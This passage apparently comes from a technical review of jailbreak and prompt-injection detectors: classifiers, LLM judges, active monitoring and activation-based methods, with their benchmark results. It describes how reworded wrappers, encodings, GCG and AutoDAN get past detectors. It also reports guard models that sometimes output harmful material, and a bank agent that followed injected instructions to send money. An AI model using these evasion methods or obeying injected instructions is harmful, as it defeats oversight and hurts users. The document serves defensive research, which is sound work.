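The argument is weaker for wrappers like DAN, which state that the rules no longer apply. Harmless prompts seldom need to do that, so a detector that looks for attempts to defeat the rules could reasonably flag such a statement even when the request is innocent. But users can word the statement in countless ways and rewrite a wrapper in seconds. Small rewordings raised the average success rate of JailbreakHub's wrappers against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, restoring roughly 30% to 50% of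 the success they had lost since March. That model apparently had a safeguard that refused even harmless arithmetic inside the old wrappers, but it often failed to stop reworded ones.

More sophisticated detectors also wrongly flag innocent role play. *SelfGuard* (2026) tested four detectors for models that accept both text and images, using 218 harmless role-play prompts, and found false positive rates from 6.9% to 34.0%. SelfGuard's own detector had the lowest rate, but it flagged 18.3% of harmless prompts with safety-related words. The prompts were made to resemble attacks, so these rates would probably be lower in ordinary traffic.

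### Attack wording and sensitive content

A detector that responds to the style of well-known jailbreaks can also make the opposite error and pass a risky text because it is written plainly. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) give a small example in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, a November 2026 study of AI agents. They ran PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, on three texts in an obvious jailbreak style and five "payload examples". It flagged all three jailbreak-style texts and none of the payload examples.

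"Payload" has a different meaning here. Four of the five examples contained invented sensitive data, such as a key or customer records, of the kind an attacker might trick an agent into sending. The fifth was a harmless summary, so PromptGuard 2 was right to pass it. PromptGuard 2 is meant to detect attacks, not leaks, so passing the other four was a mistake only if someone had relied on it to stop leaks too.

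Singh and Srinivasa caution that the three flags show the classifier responds to those three texts, but not why it passed the others. They did not record the exact version of the model. LlamaFirewall, a package that runs PromptGuard 2 with its own text preprocessing, blocked one of the five examples, and they could not fully explain the difference. Another classifier, from Protect AI, flagged three.

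PromptGuard 2 also failed to flag any of 19 bundles of files that contained instructions meant to hijack an agent. Detecting these is closer to its intended job, but the test cut each bundle off after 512 tokens, so the classifier may not have received every instruction. A test in a simulated bank avoids some of these problems. LlamaFirewall's scanner failed to flag any of the eight messages that carried an injected instruction, and the agent sent money to the attacker in all four runs that included them. Those runs covered only two tasks, each run twice, so they illustrate the error but don't measure how often it happens.

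### A narrow setting

Measuring how a user writes can work much better when a chatbot has only one purpose. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studied 2-Sigma, a platform on which medical students practise by interviewing a simulated patient. The students are supposed to ask about symptoms, take a history and reach a diagnosis. A sudden request to play a pirate is a sign that something is wrong in such an interview, though it would be unremarkable on a general chatbot.

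The data consisted of 2,302 prompts from 158 conversations. Two people labelled each prompt as a jailbreak or not, and six people rated it on four features: professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and contextual distraction (how far it pulls the conversation off course). Nguyen and colleagues averaged the ratings and fine-tuned small language models to predict them from the text. The best model for each feature accounted for 50% to 61% of the variation in the ratings. A simpler classifier then used the four predicted scores to decide whether the prompt was a jailbreak.

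Nguyen and colleagues kept 11 whole conversations, containing 281 prompts, for the final test. The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Its reported rates imply the following counts.

| Source of the four scores | Jailbreaks caught (of 61) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 220) |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50 (82.0%) | 17 (7.7%) |
| Human raters | 55 (90.2%) | 14 (6.4%) |

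With automatic scoring, the false positive rate is close to the 7.44% in NVIDIA's test, but the true positive rate is 82% instead of 31%. The comparison is loose because the two tests used very different prompts. Jailbreaks also made up an unusually high share of the test prompts (22%), and about three quarters of the flagged prompts were jailbreaks. If only 0.3% of prompts were jailbreaks and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

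Nguyen and colleagues call the four scores linguistic features, but these are not surface features like length or perplexity. Counting the characters in "Does the pain spread to your arm?" requires no knowledge of medicine, but judging the question's relevance does. The scoring models were trained on large amounts of text, in some cases including medical papers, and then on human judgements. For contextual distraction, they could also use the earlier messages in the conversation. The study therefore supports using language models to assess meaning in a setting with clear expectations, but provides little evidence about simple measurements.

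The definition of a jailbreak also made the task easier. It covered messages that became less professional, relevant, ethical or suited to the context as a student tried to steer the model off course. The four features measure nearly the same qualities. A student who made silly jokes could count as a jailbreaker without asking for anything a model's safety training would forbid.

The system still made some of the mistakes that simpler tests make. It flagged a student who described removing makeup and walking into the room before greeting the patient, which the human labellers considered harmless, and it flagged casual replies such as "You and me both, brother!" It also missed students who politely asked the simulated patient for the answers they were supposed to work out themselves. Those messages were professional and medically relevant, and none of the four features measured whether a student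 was following the exercise.

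## Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A developer can train a classifier on prompts that people have labelled as jailbreaks or harmless, so that it learns the differences without the developer choosing measurements such as length or perplexity in advance. The developer can also skip the training and instruct a general-purpose language model to judge each prompt.

### Training a prompt classifier

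Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of ordinary text. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer turns that list into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w is a list of weights, w · h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. For each labelled prompt, the training program calculates a loss, which is −ln(score) for a jailbreak and −ln(1 − score) for a harmless prompt. A jailbreak that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. The program adjusts w, b and usually the language model's own weights to reduce the loss, and repeats this over thousands of examples.

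The developer then sets the threshold using harmless prompts that were not in the training data. If there are 10,000 of them, flagging every prompt that scores at or above the 100th-highest score gives a false positive rate of 1%. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, which a few unusual prompts can change substantially.

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained classifiers on the jailbreaks and ordinary prompts in JailbreakHub, plus 78 jailbreaks from a second collection. They added reworded copies by translating prompts into Spanish and back, then replacing some words with synonyms. Their best classifier was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a 2018 Google language model with 110 million parameters. Across 30 random splits of the data into training and test sets, it caught 98.3% of jailbreaks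 on average. Its accuracy was 98.4%, which implies a false positive rate of about 1.6%.

A simpler classifier that used only word frequencies did almost as well, catching 95.7%. BERT caught at most 81.0% when its own weights stayed fixed and only the final classifier was trained.

JailbreakHub contains many slight variations of the same wrappers, so a random split puts near copies of test prompts into the training set. The 98.3% therefore mostly measures how well the classifier detects jailbreaks similar to those it was trained on.

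### Leaving out a type of jailbreak

To estimate how the classifier would handle a new kind of jailbreak, Hawkins and colleagues removed all examples of one type from the training data and tested on that type alone. They did this for each of the five most suitable types.

| Type left out of training | Jailbreaks caught |
|---|---|
| Character role play | 96% |
| Claim to be a superior model | 100% |
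| "Sudo mode" (claimed administrator access) | 100% |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 96% |
| Ethical appeal (a moral reason to break the rules) | 92% |

These results are better than one might expect, but the omitted types were not very different from the training data. The three types in the middle of the table all involve claims of special privilege, so leaving out one still left two similar types to train on. The ethical appeals were the most distinctive, and the classifier missed a larger share of them than of any other type.

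The type labels were also imperfect. People labelled only a small part of the collection, and other classifiers, with accuracies of just over 80%, labelled the rest, so some examples of a supposedly unseen type probably remained in the training data.

The jailbreaks also all came from the same early period and shared some of its vocabulary. Both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts often mentioned ChatGPT, but jailbreaks were more likely to mention OpenAI, whose rules they were meant to bypass. Mentions of OpenAI would be a less useful clue for a company protecting a different model.

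Testing a classifier on whole datasets left out of its training is harder, because the classifier can't rely on quirks of the datasets it was trained on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses this method on 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies prompt-injection detectors, cites evidence that random train-test splits overstate a classifier's ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts by several percentage points, and that many of the features classifiers learn are shortcuts specific to one dataset.

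### A dataset with dates

A more realistic test is to train a detector on old prompts and evaluate it on later ones, because the prompts a detector receives change over time, which is called distribution shift. Piet and colleagues built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset to measure the effects of this shift. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023.

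About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 universal wrappers on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted wrappers up or down. Piet and colleagues used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each wrapper's votes on each day. They then simulated ten jailbreaks a day. Half the simulated users were novices, who chose a wrapper with probability proportional to its votes. The other half were experienced users, who chose a wrapper with probability proportional to how fast its votes were rising.

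Suppose three wrappers have 60, 30 and 10 votes and are gaining 0, 1 and 3 votes a day. Novices would choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and experienced users 0%, 25% and 75% of the time. If each group sends half of that day's jailbreaks, the newest wrapper would account for 42.5% of them, although it has the fewest votes.

Another 900 or so were the universal wrappers that Piet and colleagues had found in JailbreakHub. They used keywords and text patterns to remove 1,036 single-purpose role-plays, which could not be combined with other payloads. They then used further patterns to pick out 318 likely universal wrappers, confirmed 223 of these manually, and sorted the remaining 1,320 prompts by hand. They added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that had no payload, drawing from a set of more than 3,900, so that a detector could not succeed by memorising a few common requests.

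The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues left out JailbreakHub's own harmless prompts because most came from forums about role play and similar topics, which are not typical of chatbot use.

These choices make the dataset cleaner but also easier to classify. All 1,036 removed role-plays came from FlowGPT, the only site where Shen and colleagues had found the Exception and Narrative communities. Prompts from these communities are among the hardest to recognise. The dataset also has few harmless personas and few harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers. Three quarters of the jailbreaks use one of 76 wrappers, so each of these wrappers appears about 40 times on average. The dates on which they appear depend partly on assumptions about users.

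### Drift and weekly retraining

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Across the whole period, it missed 4.2% of jailbreaks.

One remedy is to label every new prompt by hand and retrain each week, but that would be far too expensive for a large service. Piet and colleagues let the detector provide the labels instead, a method called self-training:

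1. People label the first month of prompts, and the developer trains a detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt that arrives in the following week.
3. The developer adds these prompts to the training data, treating the labels as correct, and trains a new detector on everything collected so far.
4. The new detector takes over for the next week, and the process repeats.

Self-training reduced the miss rate to 0.3% at the same false positive rate, and retraining with correct labels did no better.

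A detector can improve by training on its own classifications. Suppose that users of the publisher's chatbot gradually rewrite the gossiping-librarian wrapper. In the first week, they turn the librarian into an archivist, and the detector still recognises the prompt. After retraining on that version, it also recognises the next one, in which the archivist works in a museum. The original detector might have missed the museum version because it had not been trained on a prompt so similar.

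If the users had suddenly switched to a completely different wrapper, the detector might have labelled it harmless, and retraining on that label would have reproduced the error in the next detector. Self-training therefore depends on changes being small enough for the current detector to label most new prompts correctly. The results were much worse with less initial data or less frequent retraining.

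| Human-labelled data at the start | Retraining | Caught with no retraining | Caught with self-training | Caught with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| One week | Monthly | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One week | Every two months | 95.5% | 95.5% | 99.6% |

The figures above are for a false positive rate of 0.3%. Self-training can also make a classifier catch fewer jailbreaks. When Piet and colleagues trained only a final layer on top of a fixed Llama model, self-training lowered the share of jailbreaks caught from 96.4% to 95.6% at a false positive rate of 1%. Training on correct labels instead raised it to 99.9%. Retraining the full model on only the half of the data it was least sure about lowered the share slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%.

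The method also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. The wrappers in the dataset changed as users tried to get past ChatGPT's safety training, not past this classifier. An attacker who searched for prompts that the classifier missed could cause a more sudden change, and each miss would enter the next training set with the wrong label.

In a test with two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, the self-trained detector caught only 9% of one kind and 12% of the other. For such sudden changes, Piet and colleagues propose a separate monitor that checks whether a suspected wrapper also works with other payloads.

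Later systems try to detect when a classifier needs updating. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard's success rate fell by 20% to 60% on jailbreaks unlike those in its training data. Its own detector measures each prompt's distance from familiar data, relative to how spread out that data is, and updates only when a prompt is unusually distant. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes monitoring attacks as a group and raising an alarm when they have changed enough to justify recalibrating the detector. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of updates to a small classifier in a real product. In each round, the current classifier helps filter the training data for its successor, so some of its errors could carry over.

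### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

Companies also publish classifiers that other developers can use without training their own. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten of them on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

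These accuracies are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's figures for harmful and harmless prompts can be used to estimate how many harmful prompts each classifier caught in each set.

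| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The estimates confirm the large drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. But Llama Guard's apparent 26-point drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite Guardian was equally consistent, but its small drop is not a good reason to choose it, because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts and passed only 65.7% of the harmless ones.

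Young suggests that some classifiers may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the results cannot prove this. The new prompts also differed in style, as many presented the request as business or research, while most public prompts asked openly for something harmful or used a well-known wrapper. Classifiers got 96.8% of the business prompts wrong.

Some of these errors are debatable. In one published example, a user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. Either an impostor or a real supplier could ask that. Young created the new prompts for this study and chose styles expected to work, so the results don't show how often a classifier would miss typical new jailbreaks.

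### Instructing a general model to judge

A language-model judge needs no labelled examples. The developer sends each prompt to a general model with an instruction such as "Output 1 if this prompt is harmful and 0 if it is not". For the publisher's chatbot, the instruction could be "Output 1 if answering this message would reveal how a novel ends". The judge could then tell a reader who asks Mabel the librarian where to start from one who asks her which suspect is guilty. To protect a different secret, the publisher would only have to change the instruction.

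A judge that outputs only 0 or 1 gives the developer no threshold to adjust, although some systems also ask the judge how confident it is. The wording of the instruction can greatly affect a judge's accuracy. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) gave four models three instructions for spotting harmful requests. Switching from a very short instruction to a longer one about usage policies lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 93.9% to 86.1% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 74.5% to 84.5%. An instruction tuned for one judge may therefore work poorly for another.

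### OpenAI's jailbreak check

OpenAI Guardrails, a toolkit for developers, includes a judge of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the check sends a model up to the last ten turns of a conversation, so it can catch a user who gradually works towards a forbidden request. The model classifies whether the user is trying to get around the rules and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The check flags the conversation if the confidence reaches a threshold, which is 0.7 in the example settings.

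The check looks for manipulation rather than harmful content, so it should flag an order to act as DAN but leave a plain request for dangerous instructions to a separate moderation filter. OpenAI recommends starting with a confidence threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if there are too many false alarms, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attempts. It warns that smaller models give less reliable confidence values.

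OpenAI tested the check on 4,000 conversations. Half were jailbreaks from three public collections, and half were harmless five-turn conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote, starting from harmless prompts in an existing dataset. All four models in the test are now well behind current ones.

| Judge | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false positive rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.7% | 7.4 seconds |
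| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 7.1 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 3.0 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 mini (default) | 0% | 1.5 seconds |

The smaller models' zeros probably arose because they gave their highest confidence to more than 1% of the harmless conversations, so no useful threshold could bring the false positive rate down to 1%. The precision published for GPT-4.1 mini implies that it can still catch at least 90% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of about 3%. If 0.3% of conversations were jailbreaks, only about one in 12 of its flags would be right. The default judge is therefore much less suitable for blocking users automatically than GPT-4.1, which takes about twice as long.

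The artificial conversations may also partly explain the nearly perfect scores. A judge could have relied on differences in style between GPT-4.1's writing and the jailbreak collections. Waibl and colleagues suspected a similar problem in their own benchmark, where a small model from the French company Mistral caught 97% of harmful requests. An uncensored Mistral model had written some of them. When a model from another family paraphrased those requests, the Mistral judge's score fell to 94%, while other judges' scores barely changed.

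### Specialised detectors and general models

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised detectors with six general models, each told to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The study, known as BELLS, used 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks made with templates, encodings and an automated method.

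| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.8% | 86.6% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 89.6% | 78.6% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 60.5% | 76.4% | 0.7% |
| NeMo | Specialised | 79.5% | 86.2% | 18.9% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 77.8% | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 79.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
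| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 54.5% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

The original table appears to have the headings for its two detection rates reversed. They are switched here to match the study's separate results for each category of harm.

Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that detecting misuse requires general ability, because all six general models had a higher overall score than any specialised detector. Plain harmful requests count for a quarter of that score, and LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are not designed to catch them. On jailbreaks alone, the gap is smaller, and three specialised detectors beat DeepSeek V3. NeMo is a questionable example of a specialised detector, since it consisted of GPT-3.5 with a detailed instruction. GPT-4 may have had a slight advantage because it provided the first set of labels, although people reviewed the harmful and borderline ones.

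Waibl and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer systems. They also tested what happens when someone puts a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper, which the first study had left out of its score.

| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests in wrappers flagged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 seconds |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 seconds |
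| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 seconds |
| GPT-5 mini | General | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 seconds |
| PIGuard | Specialised | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 seconds |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Specialised | 52% | 31% | 0.03 seconds |

The specialised detectors apparently reacted to the wrapper, while the general models reacted more to the request itself. Waibl and colleagues count every flag on a harmless request as a mistake because they want to detect harmful intent, not attempts to defeat the rules.

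Specialised detectors also did well on familiar material. Prompt Guard 2 caught 93.1% of real jailbreaks from JailbreakHub, while GPT-5.4 caught 73.6%. On Waibl and colleagues' own jailbreaks, which included encodings and requests hidden among harmless questions, Prompt Guard 2 caught about 18% and GPT-5.4 caught 83.4%. GPT-5.4's lower score on JailbreakHub may be partly because many prompts in that dataset are wrappers without a payload, which a judge asked about harmful requests could reasonably pass.

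General models no longer have an advantage on plain harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, while the best general model caught 93.5%. A small classifier for harmful requests may therefore be enough for most traffic, with a general model reserved for prompts that contain a wrapper.

### Shared weaknesses

The main objection to language-model judges is that a prompt may mislead both the protected model and the judge. Young saw something similar in two classifiers built from language models. NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety answered the user instead of classifying the prompt in 13.6% of its responses, and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B did so in 11.1%. Some of those answers contained the harmful material that the classifier was supposed to block. An automated check found these cases, and Young confirmed only a sample by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety*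 (2026), which covers models that judge replies, also cites evidence that judges become less reliable when they face jailbreaks.

However, a judge and the assistant it protects share only some weaknesses. Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answered prompts that they had classified as harmful in a separate test. This happened with up to 30% of prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than 50% for Mistral Large. Even a second copy of the same model can therefore catch some jailbreaks that the first would answer. A likely reason is that an assistant has to choose between following the user's instructions and refusing, whereas a judge follows its own instructions when it calls a prompt harmful.

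Giving the judge a different task does not help if it cannot read the payload. In Waibl and colleagues' test, the typical general model caught only 10.1% of harmful requests drawn as large letters made of keyboard characters. Two specialised detectors caught at least 90%, but they also flagged at least 88% of harmless requests drawn the same way, so they were probably reacting to the format.

Some judges also fail to give a verdict. The open model gpt-oss-20b gave a usable verdict for only 13,960 of the 19,049 prompts in the jailbreak test, and Waibl and colleagues left the rest out of its error rates. A real system would have to let those prompts through unchecked or block them all, including the harmless ones.

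## Separating the wrapper from the request

A single score for a whole prompt combines what the user wants with how the user has presented it. Several methods examine the two separately. Active monitoring cuts the request out of the prompt and puts other requests in its place. Other methods look for two separate signals in the model's activations.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring to find new kinds of jailbreak, which their self-trained classifier tended to miss. It tests directly whether a wrapper works with many payloads, so it needs no training examples. It has three steps:

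1. A moderation filter reads the model's reply to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if the reply was harmful.
2. A language model separates the wrapper from the payload. It returns the prompt with a placeholder where the payload was, along with a copy of the payload.
3. The system puts ten test payloads into the placeholder, one at a time, and sends the resulting prompts to a small model, Mistral 7B. The filter identifies the type of harm in each reply, such as violence or self-harm. If the replies contain at least five different types, the system marks the original prompt as a universal jailbreak.

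The first step saves a lot of computation. Of the WildChat prompts that Piet and colleagues screened for their dataset, only about 1,200 (6%) drew a toxic reply from Mistral. If only those prompts went on to the third step, the system would generate, on average, about 0.6 extra replies per ordinary prompt instead of ten.

In the second step, GPT-4o mini separated prompts correctly 95% of the time when given a few worked examples. Because the model returns both the wrapper and the payload, the system can often recover the wrapper even if one of the two answers is wrong.

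The test payloads were chosen because the small models Mistral and Vicuna consistently refused them when they were sent alone but answered them inside well-known jailbreaks. Each payload covers a different type of harm.

### Counting types of harm

Counting harmful replies would not be enough to identify a wrapper. Suppose the publisher tests prompts with ten requests for different kinds of secrets, such as a killer's identity, the plot of an unpublished sequel and the real name behind a pseudonym. The chatbot answers most of them when they are inside the gossiping-librarian wrapper.

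Another user has asked the chatbot to finish a long story that stops just before the butler confesses. The extraction step replaces the final sentence with a test request, but the chatbot ignores it and writes the confession. All ten replies are forbidden, but they all reveal the same kind of secret.

| Prompt (invented results) | Forbidden replies | Kinds of secret | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|---|
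| Gossiping librarian | 9 of 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Unfinished confession story | 10 of 10 | 1 | No |
| Persona that the chatbot refuses to play | 0 of 10 | 0 | No |

Piet and colleagues often saw the second pattern with long prompts and with jailbreaks written for a single purpose.

With a threshold of five, the system can miss weak wrappers. If each test payload had an independent 80% chance of producing its own type of harm, the count would reach the threshold 99% of the time. That would fall to 62% if each payload had a 50% chance, and to 15% if each had a 30% chance.

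### Familiar and unfamiliar jailbreaks

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful reply (the paper's introduction misprints this as a true positive rate). It missed 18.5% of all attempts, mostly because its first step discards any prompt that gets a harmless reply. Some of those prompts had weak wrappers or mild payloads, and others were so long that Mistral had little room to answer.

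The self-trained classifier missed only 0.2% at the same false positive rate, so it is clearly better on familiar jailbreaks. The ranking reversed on the two machine-generated kinds absent from the dataset: GCG, which adds gibberish to a request, and AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreaks by repeated mutation and selection.

| Kind | Prompts | Drew a harmful reply | Caught by active monitoring | Caught by the classifier |
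|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 40% | 9% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 59% | 12% |

Active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the GCG prompts that drew a harmful reply. Piet and colleagues attribute the misses to the extraction step, which worked poorly when part of a prompt was nonsense.

Some false alarms came from harmful requests without any wrapper. Mistral, whose safety training is weak, sometimes answered these requests and then tended to answer the test payloads too. Other false alarms came from harmless prompts with words like "wound" or "abuse". If 0.3% of prompts were jailbreaks, only about one flag in five would be correct. The method also acts only after the model has replied. For these reasons, it is better suited to finding new wrappers for analysts to examine than to blocking users. Analysts could then add what they find to the classifier's training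 data.

### Two directions in a model's activations

*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the request and the wrapper in the model's activations. It takes the activations for a prompt's last token, which depend on all the text before it, and treats them as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The main direction from harmless prompts to plainly harmful ones represents harmful content, and the main direction from plainly harmful prompts to jailbreaks represents whatever the wrapper adds.

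For a new prompt with activations e, the detector calculates

harm score = cos(e − average of harmless prompts, harm direction)

jailbreak score = cos(e − average of harmful prompts, jailbreak direction)

where the cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. It flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. In principle, a harmless question to Mabel the librarian would pass because its harm score is low. "Who is the murderer?" without a wrapper would also pass, which leaves the chatbot to refuse it.

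To interpret the directions, Zhang and colleagues found the words in the model's vocabulary that best matched each one. In Mistral 7B, the harm direction matched "caution" and "warning". For several kinds of jailbreak, the jailbreak direction matched "sure" or "yes", and for AutoDAN it matched "character" and "persona". This fits the idea of competing objectives, since the model seems to represent both the harm and a reason to comply. But for some other jailbreaks, the best matches were fragments with no obvious meaning.

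The detector averaged an F1 score of 94 out of 100 across nine kinds of jailbreak and five models, after calibration with only 30 jailbreak prompts. Handwritten jailbreaks from JailbreakHub were among the harder ones to detect. On Mistral 7B, accuracy was 84% for these, compared with 99% for base64 jailbreaks. The harmless test prompts were plain instructions from Alpaca, so the test provides little evidence about how the detector handles harmless requests in suspicious wrappers.

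### Pairs of prompts with the same goal or framing

*Hiding in Plain Text* uses *goal* for what the user wants and *framing* for how the user presents it. These resemble the payload and the wrapper, but a framing can run through a whole prompt, so it doesn't have to be a separable piece of text.

To get examples that vary one and not the other, the researchers started with known jailbreaks and harmless requests. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite some prompts with a new goal in the same framing, and others with a new framing for the same goal. For the publisher's chatbot, four such prompts might be:

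| | Goal: learn who did it | Goal: choose a first book |
|---|---|---|
| **Framing: chat with a librarian** | "Mabel, who turns out to be guilty?" | "Mabel, which book should I read first?" |
| **Framing: scene from a play** | "Write a scene in which the detective names the killer." | "Write a scene in which a bookseller recommends a first book." |

Prompts in the same column share a goal, and prompts in the same row share a framing. The full collection, GoalFrameBench, contains 6,269 prompts, including a plain version of each goal. These prompts form about 87,000 pairs with the same goal and about 89,000 with the same framing.

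A small network then reads a language model's activations, without changing the model, and produces two lists of numbers, g for the goal and f for the framing. Its training has three aims. The first is to give prompts with the same goal similar values of g. For prompt i and a partner p with the same goal, the loss is

loss = −ln[ exp(gᵢ·gₚ / τ) / (exp(gᵢ·gₚ / τ) + Σ exp(gᵢ·gⱼ / τ)) ]

where the dot product measures similarity, the sum runs over prompts j with other goals, and τ is 0.1. Suppose there is one other prompt. If the similarity is 0.9 with the partner and 0.5 with the other prompt, the loss is 0.02. If the two similarities are the other way round, it is 4.02. Training therefore pulls the two requests for the killer's name together and pushes them away from the requests for a first book. A matching loss does the same for f, using pairs with the same framing.

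The second aim is to keep g and f from duplicating each other, so the loss rises when the two lists for one prompt are similar. The third is to preserve information, so another network has to reconstruct the original activations from g and f together.

### How well the separation works

The separation is only partial. In Llama 3 8B, the goal accounted for 37% of the variation in g and the framing for 18%. The goal accounted for 18% of the variation in f and the framing for 22%, so the framing list contained almost as much information about the goal as about the framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* gives two conflicting sets of figures for Mistral 7B, one of which shows almost no separation.

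The paper's detector, FrameShield, uses only f. It measures how f varies across about 1,200 harmless prompts and sets aside the directions that explain 80% of that variation. It then adds up a new prompt's squared deviations in the remaining directions, after scaling each by its usual spread. It flags a prompt as suspicious if the total exceeds the estimated 95th percentile for harmless prompts. Even if that estimate is right, FrameShield flags 5% of harmless prompts, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

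On GoalFrameBench, FrameShield's accuracy across eight models ranged from 74% to 94% when the researchers selected each model's most informative layer, and from 58% to 82% when they always used the last layer. JBShield's accuracy was 59% to 75%, well below the results in its own paper.

The errors behind these accuracies are very different. If half the test prompts were jailbreaks, the published F1 scores imply that FrameShield, using the selected layer of Llama 3 8B, caught only about half of the jailbreaks but raised few false alarms. Using the last layer of Llama 2 7B, it would have caught nearly all the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged about four in five harmless prompts.

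In a second comparison, on the original jailbreaks, the F1 scores imply that the two detectors were tested on different mixtures of prompts. Llama Guard's results fit a test that contained only jailbreaks, while FrameShield's imply that at most about a sixth of the prompts were jailbreaks. The larger gap in accuracy here, with 92% for FrameShield on Mistral 7B and 74% for Llama Guard, may therefore reflect the difference in prompts.

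Framing alone is also a poor basis for detecting jailbreaks when harmful and harmless goals appear in similar framings, as they do by design in GoalFrameBench. If f contained only the framing, FrameShield would give both versions nearly the same score, and no threshold could separate them. Some of FrameShield's success therefore probably comes from information about the goal that remains in f, or from differences in how GPT-4.1 worded harmful and harmless prompts. The paper recommends keeping some overlap between g and f, partly because detection may depend on it.

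A detector that relied only on framing should also work just as well on new goals. When the researchers left some categories of goal out of the reference prompts, accuracy on those categories was sometimes much lower. With the selected layer, it was 65% instead of 94% on Qwen2.5 7B and 59% instead of 81% on Vicuna 13B, but on Llama 3 8B it was higher, at 83% instead of 76%.

### Whether activation classifiers detect harm

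Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *False Sense of Security* that classifiers trained on activations may learn how people phrase harmful requests rather than what makes them harmful. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of seven models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but caught between 0% and 30.5% of harmful requests in HarmBench, a collection they had not seen.

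To find out why, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with innocent ones while keeping the grammar and length. The classifiers still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions from two of the datasets, the share labelled harmful fell to between 0% and 17%. The classifiers also reacted to particular words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

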